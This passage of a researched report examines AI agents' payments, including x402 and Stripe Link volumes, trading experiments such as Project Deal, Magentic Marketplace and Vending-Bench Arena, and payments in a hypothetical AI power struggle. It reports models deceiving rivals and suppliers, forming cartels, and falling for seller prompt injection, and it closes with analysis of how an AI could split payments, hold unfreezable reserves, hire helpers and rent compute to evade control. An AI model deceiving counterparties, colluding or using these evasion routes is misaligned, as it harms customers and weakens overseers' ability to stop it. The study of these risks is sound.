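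Some stablecoins avoid most of this volatility and have no company behind them that can freeze a holder's balance. But they usually depend on a pool of other assets to keep their value, and in some cases the pool includes USDC, which Circle can freeze. Coins designed to hide who paid whom are harder to trace than bitcoin, whose ledger is public. Many exchanges have stopped handling these coins, and from July 2027 EU law will bar licensed crypto companies from handling them.

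An agent that uses any of these assets still has to deal with the other parties in the table. A cloud company can refuse an agent's business whatever the agent pays with, and an exchange can refuse to turn bitcoin into dollars if it objects to where the bitcoin came from. The agent also can't reverse a payment it made by mistake or ask an issuer to freeze stolen tokens. These assets are therefore most useful to an agent that expects its money to be frozen and can buy what it needs from the few sellers who accept them. For an agent that buys data and translations for its owner, USDC is more useful in almost every way.

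## How much AI agents pay and whom they pay

AI agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, according to figures from the data company Allium reported in Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. The average payment was about five cents. Stablecoin transfers of all kinds came to $891 billion in the same quarter, or more than $400 million an hour, according to The Block's *Stablecoins move over $400 million per hour on average* (2026). The agents' total for the quarter equals about 33 seconds of stablecoin transfers at that rate.

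Agents that shop with a person's card or digital wallet pay far less often but spend more. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) reported that these agents bought about $20 million of goods over the Black Friday period. That money went through a single wallet service, Stripe's Link.

### One month of x402 on Base

Jin and colleagues explain their counting method in more detail than anyone else who has published a total. Their count covers the 30 days up to 3 August 2026.

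1. From a public list of 21 facilitators, they took 105 addresses on Base and collected the transactions that those addresses sent or that the facilitators' contracts handled.
2. They read the payer, payee and amount in each payment authorisation.
3. They kept a payment only if the ledger also recorded a USDC transfer with the same three details.
4. They removed duplicates.

This left 11,641,544 payments worth $639,049, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. In the month, the average buyer made 689 payments totaling about $38, and the average seller received less than $8.

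The count leaves out other blockchains, other tokens and any facilitator missing from the list. None of the four steps removes payments people make to themselves. Each "buyer" or "seller" is an address, and one company can use many. The seller count looks especially inflated, because in mid-May the tracking site x402scan listed only 1,853 servers that accepted x402, according to Ling and colleagues.

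Payment sizes vary widely around the five-cent average. More than 87% of payments fall between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, which summarises a report by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. But in June, crypto.news quoted Chainalysis as finding that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value. If that share held in July, fewer than 607,000 of the payments that Jin and colleagues counted, about 5%, accounted for nearly all the money.

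A single customer can also distort the count. The blockchain data company Bitquery describes a wallet on Base that has bought from one seller about three times a second since the middle of July, at roughly $0.007 a time. It kept this up for 52 days without stopping for more than a few minutes. Three purchases a second is 259,200 a day, so in the last 19 days of the period that Jin and colleagues covered, the wallet would have made

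19 × 259,200 ≈ 4.9 million

payments. If its facilitator was on their list, this one wallet accounts for about 42% of their payments but only 5% of the money.

### Why the published totals disagree

Visa and the data company Artemis put the adjusted total at 109 million x402 transactions since launch, worth $15 million. In late April 2026, Coinbase claimed 69,000 active agents and 165 million transactions worth about $50 million, according to a blog post by the infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz. A September headline in the Korean outlet Wikitree gave 176 million payments worth $73 million (채, 2026, *코인베이스, AI 에이전트 결제 1억7600만 건인데 거래액은 7300만 달러 그쳐*). iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) gives 75 million payments worth $24 million for 30 days in July.

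| Origin of the figure | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to 3 August 2026, Base only | 11.64 million | $639,049 | $0.055 |
| Allium, in Coin-Turk | July to September 2026 | 68.3 million | $3.7 million | $0.054 |
| Visa and Artemis | Since launch, adjusted | 109 million | $15 million | $0.14 |
| Coinbase, in BlockEden.xyz | Launch to April 2026 | 165 million | About $50 million | $0.30 |
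| 채 | Reported in September 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | $0.41 |
| iProUP | 30 days in July 2026 | 75 million | $24 million | $0.32 |

Some of these figures can't come from the same counting method. Coinbase claimed 165 million in April, but Ling and colleagues cite an all-time count of about 130 million from the data platform Dune in May, and a running total can't fall. The increase of 11 million between April and September, to 176 million, is also too small, since Jin and colleagues found more than 11 million payments in one month on Base alone. iProUP's July figure is higher than Allium's count for the whole quarter.

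The two lowest averages in the table agree well. Allium's total is 22.8 million payments a month. Base carried 54% of x402 transactions in May, and that share of Allium's total is 12.3 million, close to the 11.64 million that Jin and colleagues found. Chainalysis's figures for Base also fit. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis's running total rose from just over 100 million in June to over 138 million in October, or roughly ten million a month. Agents' x402 purchases therefore probably amounted to one or two million dollars a month in mid-2026, unless these counts missed a large facilitator.

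The low totals may leave out a payment processor that Bitquery found, which charged a 1% fee on Base and earned $59,295 in August. If all of that came from the fee, the processor handled about $5.9 million that month, nine times the value that Jin and colleagues found for all of Base. These could be larger transfers that other analysts don't count as purchases, but the gap is a reason to treat the low totals as estimates.

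Estimates of the value paid depend most on how an analyst filters the data. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion settled in August on five Ethereum-type blockchains, but 88% of it went through one bridging contract, which moves tokens from one blockchain to another. Moving one's own tokens is not a purchase. The same problem affects stablecoin statistics in general. According to an analysis of Allium's data that Allium cites, real payments made up between $350 billion and $550 billion of the $62 trillion in stablecoin transfers in 2025, or less than 1%.

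Self-dealing is harder to filter out. Someone with two wallets can create 1,000 payments and $1,000 of volume by sending the same dollar back and forth. Coinbase's free monthly allowance would cover the facilitator fees. An analyst can look for money that returns to its source, but a careful operator can send it through more wallets first.

Token speculation causes a similar problem. Sellers can use x402 to sell newly created coins as well as services such as weather forecasts. The ledger records a USDC payment in both cases, so a rush to buy a coin looks like a surge in demand for agent services.

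### Growth since 2025

x402 began almost from zero. Chainalysis recorded only about 1,500 payments in mid-2025, according to wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. Dune counted about 2.45 million through Coinbase's facilitator during the autumn surge, and another 839,000 through the next two. The monthly series that Ling and colleagues plot peaks in late 2025 and then contracts.

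The decline did not last. Artemis's daily count for Base rose fourfold, from 159,600 on 13 March 2026 to 672,800 on 10 June, according to a report that Crypto News Navigator carried. However, both figures are for single days, and Jin and colleagues found a July average of 388,051. The June increase coincided with the travel company Travala's launch of a hotel-booking service for agents, but the timing doesn't show that hotel bookings caused it.

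How people use the wallets has changed more clearly than how much they spend. In late 2025, the median wallet made its first x402 payment 73 days after it was first funded. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap was 18 minutes. Nearly 90% of active wallets now receive more money within 30 days, up from 70% a year earlier. Chainalysis concludes that people set up these wallets for particular tasks, which is more plausible than owners of old crypto wallets trying out x402.

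The purchases include computing power, current web data, programming tools and answers from AI models. Chainalysis could locate the wallets behind some of the payments for AI models. US wallets made 88.1% of those payments, and Chinese wallets made 0.1%. Chainalysis's research director, Eric Jardine, suggests that Chinese developers may buy less because they run free models on their own machines. Chinese wallets dominated payments for security checks and automated code analysis.

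### Who is behind an address

The signature on a payment could come from an agent that compared several sellers, a short script that repeats one order, or a person who clicked a button. Bitquery attributes 71% of payments to agents, and it describes a wallet that bought the same item three times a second for 52 days as an agent. A program with no AI model could have done the same, and the constant rate suggests that nothing was making a new decision before each purchase.

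*A Stripe Company Is Bringing Its Wallets to the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports Ripple's claim that AI agents make one in four payments on the XRP Ledger. Ripple is a crypto company that develops for this blockchain, and it benefits from a high figure. It also has the same difficulty telling agents from scripts, so the claim needs a published method before anyone relies on it.

Who gets paid is just as uncertain. Xiong and colleagues link x402 payments to registered agents through the payout address in each agent's record, but they warn that x402's complicated payment routes make this difficult. The payout address is initially the owner's, so a payment to it may be for something the owner sells herself. An agent that collects payments at an unregistered address seems to earn nothing.

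Jin and colleagues instead looked at what registered agents' wallets do. Of the transactions they could classify, 68% moved tokens or gave permission to move them, and 31% were trades on crypto exchanges. These figures are weak evidence about agents' purchases because they cover only transactions that the wallets themselves sent. In x402, the facilitator usually sends the transaction for the buyer.

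None of these counts estimates how much money passes from one agent to another. The numbers of buyers and sellers do, however, set a limit on one part of it. An agent that earns money and spends it through x402 on Base would appear as both a seller and a buyer. Even if all 16,892 buyers were also sellers, at least

84,314 − 16,892 = 67,422

selling addresses, or 80%, bought nothing there that month. Some of their owners may have bought from another address or paid another way. But if earning and spending agents were common, they would have to be hiding it well, and the constant topping up of wallets also suggests that most buyers run on money from outside. The evidence fits the second of the three cases better than the third: agents mostly spend people's money on services that companies own.

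Demonstrations don't help measure how much agents pay. At an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026, agents spent just over $1,000, about as much as x402 buyers on Base spent every 70 minutes in July. The agents' wallets were prefunded, so the event showed that agents could pay, but not whether anyone would fund such purchases in ordinary business.

### Shopping with a person's card

Link lets assistants such as Meta's Muse, Instinct and Grok Bot make purchases for their users. If a shop doesn't accept Link, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card for the purchase. In October, the service for agents was available only in the US and users still had to approve each purchase, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026). An agent that pays this way lacks even the first of the four abilities.

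Stripe's figures show the number of purchases rising 38-fold in the month before 29 September. Daily spending, averaged over seven days, rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, according to Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi (cited in Inc. Russia, 2026). But Stripe gave no dollar amounts with either figure, and the service was new. The number of assistants on Link was also growing, from about 70 when Stripe prepared its September data to about 200 by mid-October (Konrad, 2026, in *Data*).

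The $20 million over Black Friday makes it possible to estimate the starting point. If it covers the four days to Cyber Monday, agents spent an average of $5 million a day. Spending in mid-November was probably lower, so the early September level was probably below

$5,000,000 / 80 = $62,500

a day. For comparison, Stripe processed $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same shopping period in 2025, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. The agents' share was therefore around 0.05%. The true share could be somewhat higher, since Tedeschi says that Link handles only a portion of Stripe's agent transactions, or lower if Stripe's total has grown since last year.

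Agent spending on Link set a record on Black Friday, 36% above the previous peak two days earlier, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). It was 95% above the previous Friday, but US online retail spending rose 245% between the same two Fridays, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to Adobe's data. The analyst Eric Seufert called the agents' increase weak for such a day. The comparison is a little unfair because travel made up more than 40% of agent spending on Link in mid-November, and people don't buy most of their flights on Black Friday.

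Figures from outside Stripe are small too, though they don't agree on how small:

| Measured by | Agents' share or number |
|---|---|
| Uber, last week of October | About 500 of some 320 million trips and orders |
| Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, around Black Friday | Orders at 55% of the retailers it examined, well under 1% of purchases |
| Bain & Company | 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide, 0.2% of their value |

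Uber's figure, which Inc. Russia also reports, is one order in 640,000. It may be too low, because Uber could mistake an agent logged in as a customer for the customer. The figure comes from press coverage rather than an Uber document explaining how the company recognised agents.

Bain's percentages imply that the average agent purchase is worth half as much as the average purchase overall. Forter, another fraud-prevention company, found almost the opposite over the Thanksgiving weekend, when agents' orders averaged $221 and orders people placed themselves averaged $98. Bain and Forter must be looking at different kinds of purchases or defining agents differently. Forter also reports that agents' orders rose 115-fold in a year, but this figure has the same weakness as Stripe's growth figures.

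Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that the research firm eMarketer expects agents to complete $1.44 billion of US retail sales in 2026. That is well above what Link has recorded. Link's agents would need 288 days at their Black Friday rate to reach that total, and they had been shopping for about three months. Other services would have to supply most of the difference.

Only 8% of consumers in Accertify's survey had let an agent buy something, and 73% were unwilling to give one their card details. Their caution is reasonable. In a Visa test, 22 agents shopped repeatedly for a television, a laptop and a hair-styling device, and only 57% of the purchases suited the user's needs. Still, more than half of those who use Link's agents have bought again, usually in the same category. Coinbase's Lincoln Murr sees a more basic obstacle to stablecoin payments, which is that most agents don't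 have a wallet with money in it.

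## Experiments in which AI agents trade with each other

Three sets of experiments examine how agents bargain and what they do when they could gain by cheating, which payment counts don't show. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models haggled over its employees' belongings. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. In Vending-Bench Arena, AI models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Andon Labs, the testing firm that runs it, published the results of the latest round in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

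| Experiment | Traders | Money | How an agent paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Claude agents for 69 employees | Real in one of four runs | The company adjusted each person's gift card afterwards |
| Magentic Marketplace | Agents for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses | Simulated | A message that accepted a seller's proposal |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Competing models, each with a vending machine | Simulated | Transfers inside the simulation |

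None of the three used a payment protocol in public use, such as x402 or AP2, and no agent had a wallet with real money in it. In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent businesses and compete for profit with real money at stake. Eight of the businesses on its page had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. These results show how hard it is for an AI to find customers, but provide little evidence about trade between agents.

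### A stronger model gets a better price

For Project Deal, Claude interviewed each employee in December 2025 about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack without asking their owners for approval.

Anthropic ran the same market four times. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs were carried out, and participants didn't learn which run it was until they had answered a survey. In that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

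For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so using the stronger model gained sellers about 13% of the average price and saved buyers about 12%. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In the most striking case, the same buyer and seller traded a broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

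Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers $18.63, but this $5.55 gap exaggerates the effect because the two averages cover different goods. The $2.45 estimate compares comparable goods, so it is a better measure of what a weak buying agent costs.

These results are fairly good evidence that a stronger model gains at a weaker one's expense, because any extra dollar one side gets on price comes from the other. But the run with real goods had no Haiku agents, so the comparison depends entirely on deals that nobody carried out, although the agents in all four runs had the same instructions from the same people. The agents also chose their own trading partners, so, as Anthropic points out, the estimates may overstate Opus's skill at bargaining if it was better at finding promising deals.

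The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Chance could easily produce that split, though with only 28 people the survey could also have missed a real preference. People who want to know whether their agent bargains badly would do better to compare prices than to trust their impression of the deal.

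Telling an agent to be tough didn't make up for a weak model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also initially asked for about $26 more. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no significant benefit from selling aggressively, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

The results from Vending-Bench are less clear. Each model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has after a year. In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three new models alone, six times each, and then together in four arena games.

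| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol, the best business operator, still won three of the four games. But competition reduced its earnings more than the others', and its lead over Opus 5.5 shrank from $5,193 to $2,436. We would expect this if the machines mainly took customers from each other. There is no sign that GPT-6 Sol made its money by outbargaining its rivals.

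General ability also doesn't guarantee success in trade. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record on Blueprint-Bench, another of the firm's tests, yet finished last in the arena behind Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### Price agreements and broken truces

All the machines in an arena game stand at the same location, so the models can easily end up in a price war. The models can also email each other, trade goods and send money. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, each model knew its rivals were AIs but not which ones, because they went by human pseudonyms.

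Whether a price agreement lasts depends on what each seller loses by breaking it. Suppose two machines each earn $20 a day at an agreed price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $35 that day, but a price war follows and both earn $10 a day from then on. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to tomorrow's profit compared with today's. Keeping the agreement is at least as profitable if

20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 35 + 10δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.6.

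A seller keeps to the agreed price if it is patient and cheats otherwise. When the game ends on a known date, even a patient seller has a reason to cheat on the last day, and a rival who expects this has a reason to cheat sooner.

The agents often cheated in the July round. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 per drink and then charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5 offered truces that, according to its reasoning logs, it already planned to break. It broke 11 truces across all the games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

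Models differ widely in how willing they are to collude, and newer ones aren't consistently more or less willing than older ones. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an earlier round. In the five games of June 2026, Fable 5 started every price-fixing scheme, Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either.

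With so few games, some of these differences may be due to chance. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten.

The models also often recognize that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". An agent that believes no real customer will suffer may behave worse in a test than it would in a real shop. The arena has no working authority. In July, the simulated management sent the same automatic reply to every complaint, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

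Misconduct wasn't a reliable way to win. Fable 5 finished last in the round where it started all the cartels. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400 and Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, even though GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds across the six games and Opus 5 paid $8.54. The leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average when it played alone, but Dagens and TechRepublic report that figure as a record in competition with other models.

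### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also keep prices high without discussing them, which economists call tacit collusion. Competition law is mainly about agreements between people and may not cover this. Researchers study tacit collusion in simulated markets where AI agents repeatedly set prices and see the results. The profits in these markets are simulated, and no agent pays another.

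*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The model received one of two prompts, neither of which told it to collude. One prompt led to significantly higher prices and profits than the other, although prices stayed further from the monopoly level than in the original study with GPT-4. A company could therefore accidentally raise prices for its customers through the wording of a prompt.

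The results of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) fit the calculation with δ. Patient agents raised prices by 22% when they all used DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% when they used a more recent closed-source model. When agents with that closed-source model pursued only immediate profit, prices fell by 29%. Mixing models of different sizes doesn't necessarily restore competition, because a larger model may settle on a high price and a smaller one may follow.

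High prices alone don't prove that sellers are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that a cartel depends on how its members would respond if one of them cut its price. If nobody would punish the cut, the price may be high because the sellers haven't found a more profitable one. Earlier studies of language models inferred punishment from price patterns or from what the agents wrote. A better test is to force one agent to undercut the others and see how they respond.

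In the vending experiments, a model that proposes a price floor and undercuts it the next day has tried to deceive its rivals, but customers don't pay cartel prices for long. The number of games with a cartel proposal is therefore a better measure of a model's willingness to break rules than of harm to customers.

Garra also compared three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the level that competition between two sellers should produce. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level. Letting another seller enter the market at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for such a market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* likewise found that plain instructions affect agents' pricing. A company that profits from high prices has little reason to write such instructions, but a new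 seller or a credible fine works without the company's cooperation.

### Paying a rival to keep its word

An agent that can send money has another way to hold a price agreement together. In the example above, a rival with a δ of 0.4 would cheat. Suppose the other seller pays it s dollars a day for as long as it keeps to the price. The rival cooperates if

20 + s ≥ 35 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 25,

so $5 a day is enough. The seller who pays still earns $15 a day instead of the $10 it would earn in a price war. But it now has more to gain by cheating, and will keep the arrangement going only if its own δ is at least 0.8.

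Opus 5 tried something similar with goods, offering rivals steep discounts on stock if they followed its demands on retail prices, according to Dagens. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Both examples show that models come up with side payments unprompted, but they are isolated, and neither account measures how often rivals accepted or how much prices rose.

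Dagens calls the discounts bribes. In a stricter sense, a bribe pays an agent to betray the person it works for. For example, a hotel might offer a travel agent program $5 to keep for itself if the program books a room that costs its user $30 more. Neither Project Deal nor Magentic Marketplace included such an offer, and the agents in both handled only their users' money.

The closest case in Project Deal to an agent being bribed was harmless. A participant named Mikaela told her agent it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf. The purchase shows that a model will pick something "for itself" when its user suggests it, but it doesn't show that a stranger's gift would turn the model against its user.

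### Deceiving a buying agent

Magentic Marketplace tests whether a seller can get a customer's agent to make a bad purchase. The agent receives a request, such as a dish and outdoor seating, and searches for businesses. It can message them, and they reply with proposals. The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is the value of getting what she wanted, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $15 on average, V is $30. A suitable restaurant that charges $14 leaves the customer $16 better off, while a $12 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating leaves her $12 worse off.

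In the manipulation tests, businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or cited made-up reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The most direct method was prompt injection, where a business's description included text that looked like a system instruction and told agents to choose that business.

The results depended heavily on the buyer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, and the manipulative business typically received less than one of three possible payments. But when restaurants used the stronger form of prompt injection on Gemini, the manipulator received 1.6 payments on average. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the manipulator when it used prompt injection. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on the two small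 models.

The resistant models passed a limited test, because the researchers wrote the misleading texts in advance. A real seller could try hundreds of versions against a particular model and keep the one that worked. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the wide differences between models probably remain a problem for anyone who can't tell which model is shopping for them.

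A seller that answers quickly may win the sale without lying. Buying agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage across all models, but their figures for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors are 60% and 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. In a related test of whether agents favour the top search result, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical in this test, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer, and the result doesn't prove that agents would miss a better offer that came later. As a simple precaution, ordinary software could collect proposals for a minute and show them to the model together.

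More choice also led to worse purchases. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. A dishonest seller might exploit this by filling the results with unsuitable listings under different names.

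AI buyers also deceive suppliers. In one solo vending run, Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was paying a competitor $1.00 per soda when it was actually paying $1.35. The supplier matched the invented price, but it could have caught the lie by asking for a receipt first. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers.

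Some false statements don't seem to have a purpose. During a negotiation in Project Deal over a day out with a dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects Claude was imitating a person online. The outing went ahead, but in a larger sale the other agent would have no easy way to tell an invented detail like this from a fact about the goods.

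## What payment systems would change in a power struggle among AI systems

In the vending-machine experiments, rival AIs competed for soda sales. In a struggle for power they would compete for computing, information and helpers, and a shared means of payment would let them buy all of these from parties that don't care who wins. The argument that payment systems would matter in such a struggle has four premises:

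1. AI systems with different aims control money.
2. Others accept that money.
3. What the money buys affects who wins.
4. Neither people nor a stronger rival can stop the payment.

All four premises have to hold for the same system at the same time. For example, an agent that holds five cents that nobody can freeze satisfies the fourth premise but not the third.

### Testing the premises

The first premise makes a claim about aims and another about control. There is little evidence for the claim about aims. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers build AI agents to optimise but can't be sure what the agents are optimising. They also cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences at all. An AI whose aims shifted from week to week would be a poor contender for power, since it might waste whatever it had saved.

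Deployers can normally take money back from the agent products now on sale. But an agent doesn't need lasting control of money to spend it. An agent with a $100 session budget could spend it for its own purposes before its owner reads the receipts. The premise about control is therefore weak for large sums and stronger for small sums that an agent spends quickly.

The second premise already holds for small services, because x402 sellers don't require buyers to identify themselves. A company that leases out thousands of chips will probably want a contract with a customer it can sue, though an AI might get around this by buying through a company or a willing person. The money must also be useful to whoever receives it. An agent that shuts down at the end of its task has no use for $5 next week, unless the money could still advance its goal then.

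The fourth premise is in tension with the third. Circle can freeze USDC at any address, but somebody has to notice the address and decide to act, whereas an x402 payment takes seconds. A freeze therefore works better against savings than against a payment already under way. Small payments are the least likely to be noticed, but also the least likely to decide a struggle. An agent could split $1 million into 100,000 payments of $10, which would cost about $100 at Coinbase's fee of a tenth of a cent per payment. But if the $1 million is for one data centre, it all reaches one seller, who can see the total and whom a court can order to stop.

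A stronger rival with no authority over the payment system could still stop a payment by stealing the payer's key, reporting the payer to the issuer, or taking over the seller's computers.

### What payment adds

Two AI systems that want the same thing can cooperate without money. Suppose B's help is worth v to A and costs B c to provide, and let w be the weight B puts on A's success. B helps for nothing if wv ≥ c. Otherwise the lowest payment it will accept is

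p = c − wv.

Say B's help is worth $100 to A and costs B $20. If B shares A's aims completely (w = 1), it helps for free. If B is indifferent (w = 0), it wants $20. If B would prefer A to fail (w = −0.5), it wants $70, which A can still afford. Payment's main effect is to let a system hire agents that don't share its aims, including some that oppose them.

Even a group of like-minded AI agents still needs dollars to buy chips, electricity and private data from companies.

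Payment can break up a group too. Suppose ten agents conspire and each expects a share worth $1,000. An outsider who offers $1,500 for evidence needs only one agent to accept. To keep everyone loyal, the conspirators would have to raise all ten shares by at least $500 each, or $5,000 in total. People could use this method against AIs as easily as a rival AI could. It fails if the conspirators don't want money or don't believe the offer.

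Finally, payment lets an agent make a one-off deal with a stranger. Without it, agent B would have to help agent A now and trust A to return the favour later. Once B has been paid, it can spend the money with anyone, though A still has to trust B to deliver unless they use escrow.

Hadfield and Koh note that money also supports the informal agreements that hold human organisations together, since one party can compensate another when a deal turns out unevenly. They ask what form of money or record-keeping could do this for AI agents, which developers usually train for narrow goals. But AIs may have alternatives to money that people lack. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that read each other's code before they act. Such programs can cooperate without money in a single encounter where ordinary players would cheat each other.

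### Two rivals bid for a third agent

Suppose systems R and S compete for a prize worth $5,000 to either, and each has an even chance of winning. R has $900 to spend and S has $600. Agent C doesn't care who wins. Hiring C raises a system's chance to 60% and lowers its rival's to 40%. Providing this help costs C $50.

Before paying C, the side that hires it can expect 0.6 × $5,000 = $3,000, and the other side can expect $2,000, so each would pay up to $1,000 for C. Half of that is for C's help and half is for keeping C away from the rival. If both can pay freely, S bids all of its $600 and R hires C for slightly more.

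Now suppose the issuer freezes R's money before the bidding. S then has no competitor and can hire C for slightly more than $50. The table rounds off these small margins and leaves out the value of R's frozen balance.

| Situation | C works for | Price | R expects | S expects | C gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can pay | Nobody | None | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Both can pay | R | $600 | $2,400 | $2,000 | $550 |
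| Issuer freezes R | S | $50 | $2,000 | $2,950 | $0 |

The freeze costs R $400 and C $550, and S gains the whole $950. C loses more than R because it no longer has two bidders. S would pay up to $950 to bring about the freeze, perhaps by gathering evidence against R or fabricating it. Both sides therefore have reason to try to influence an issuer that can freeze one of them.

Freezing both sides would return them to the first row, where each does better than in open bidding. In this example, the rivals' freedom to pay mainly benefits the agent they are bidding for.

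The issuer may not have to freeze anything for R to lose the auction. If C thinks there is a probability f that it will lose any money it gets from R, R's $900 is worth only $900(1 − f) to C. Once f exceeds one third, that is less than S's $600, and R loses.

R could prepare by keeping some money in bitcoin, which has no issuer. A reserve of $200 wouldn't win C's help, but it would raise what S has to pay C from $50 to $200. R could also look for a helper that shares its aims and needs no payment. Bargaining skill would also matter, since stronger models got better prices in Anthropic's market.

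### How much computing the payments could buy

A system in a power struggle would want computing power to run more copies of itself or to think for longer. Agents' current payments would buy very little of it. Jin and colleagues counted $639,049 of x402 payments on Base in 30 days. Take 100,000 AI chips as a round figure for a large data centre. Running them all for 720 hours uses 72 million chip-hours, so the month's payments would cover the rent only if a chip cost

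$639,049 / 72,000,000 ≈ $0.009

an hour, or less than a cent. Coinbase's x402 whitepaper from 2025 lists a minute on a graphics processor at $0.50, which is $30 an hour. At that price, the payments would keep about 30 chips running for the month. The whitepaper's figure is an example of buying by the minute, and long rentals should be much cheaper. At an assumed $2 an hour, the money would keep about 444 chips running, or 0.4% of the data centre.

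The result is similar over a longer period. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) attributes $44.1 million on Base to x402 over its study period, which would rent the 100,000 chips for nine days at $2 an hour each. Including similar transfers that no listed x402 facilitator handled raises the total to $772 million, enough for about five months. But the $44.1 million came from 491,587 paying addresses, and a contender for power would have to gather such sums under its own control.

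These figures cover only what agents pay through one protocol. An AI that gained access to a large company's bank account could spend far more. Small sums can also matter when they buy scarce information, since paying $50 to learn a rival's plans might be more useful than renting 444 chips.

### Cooperation without money in the Hugging Face attack

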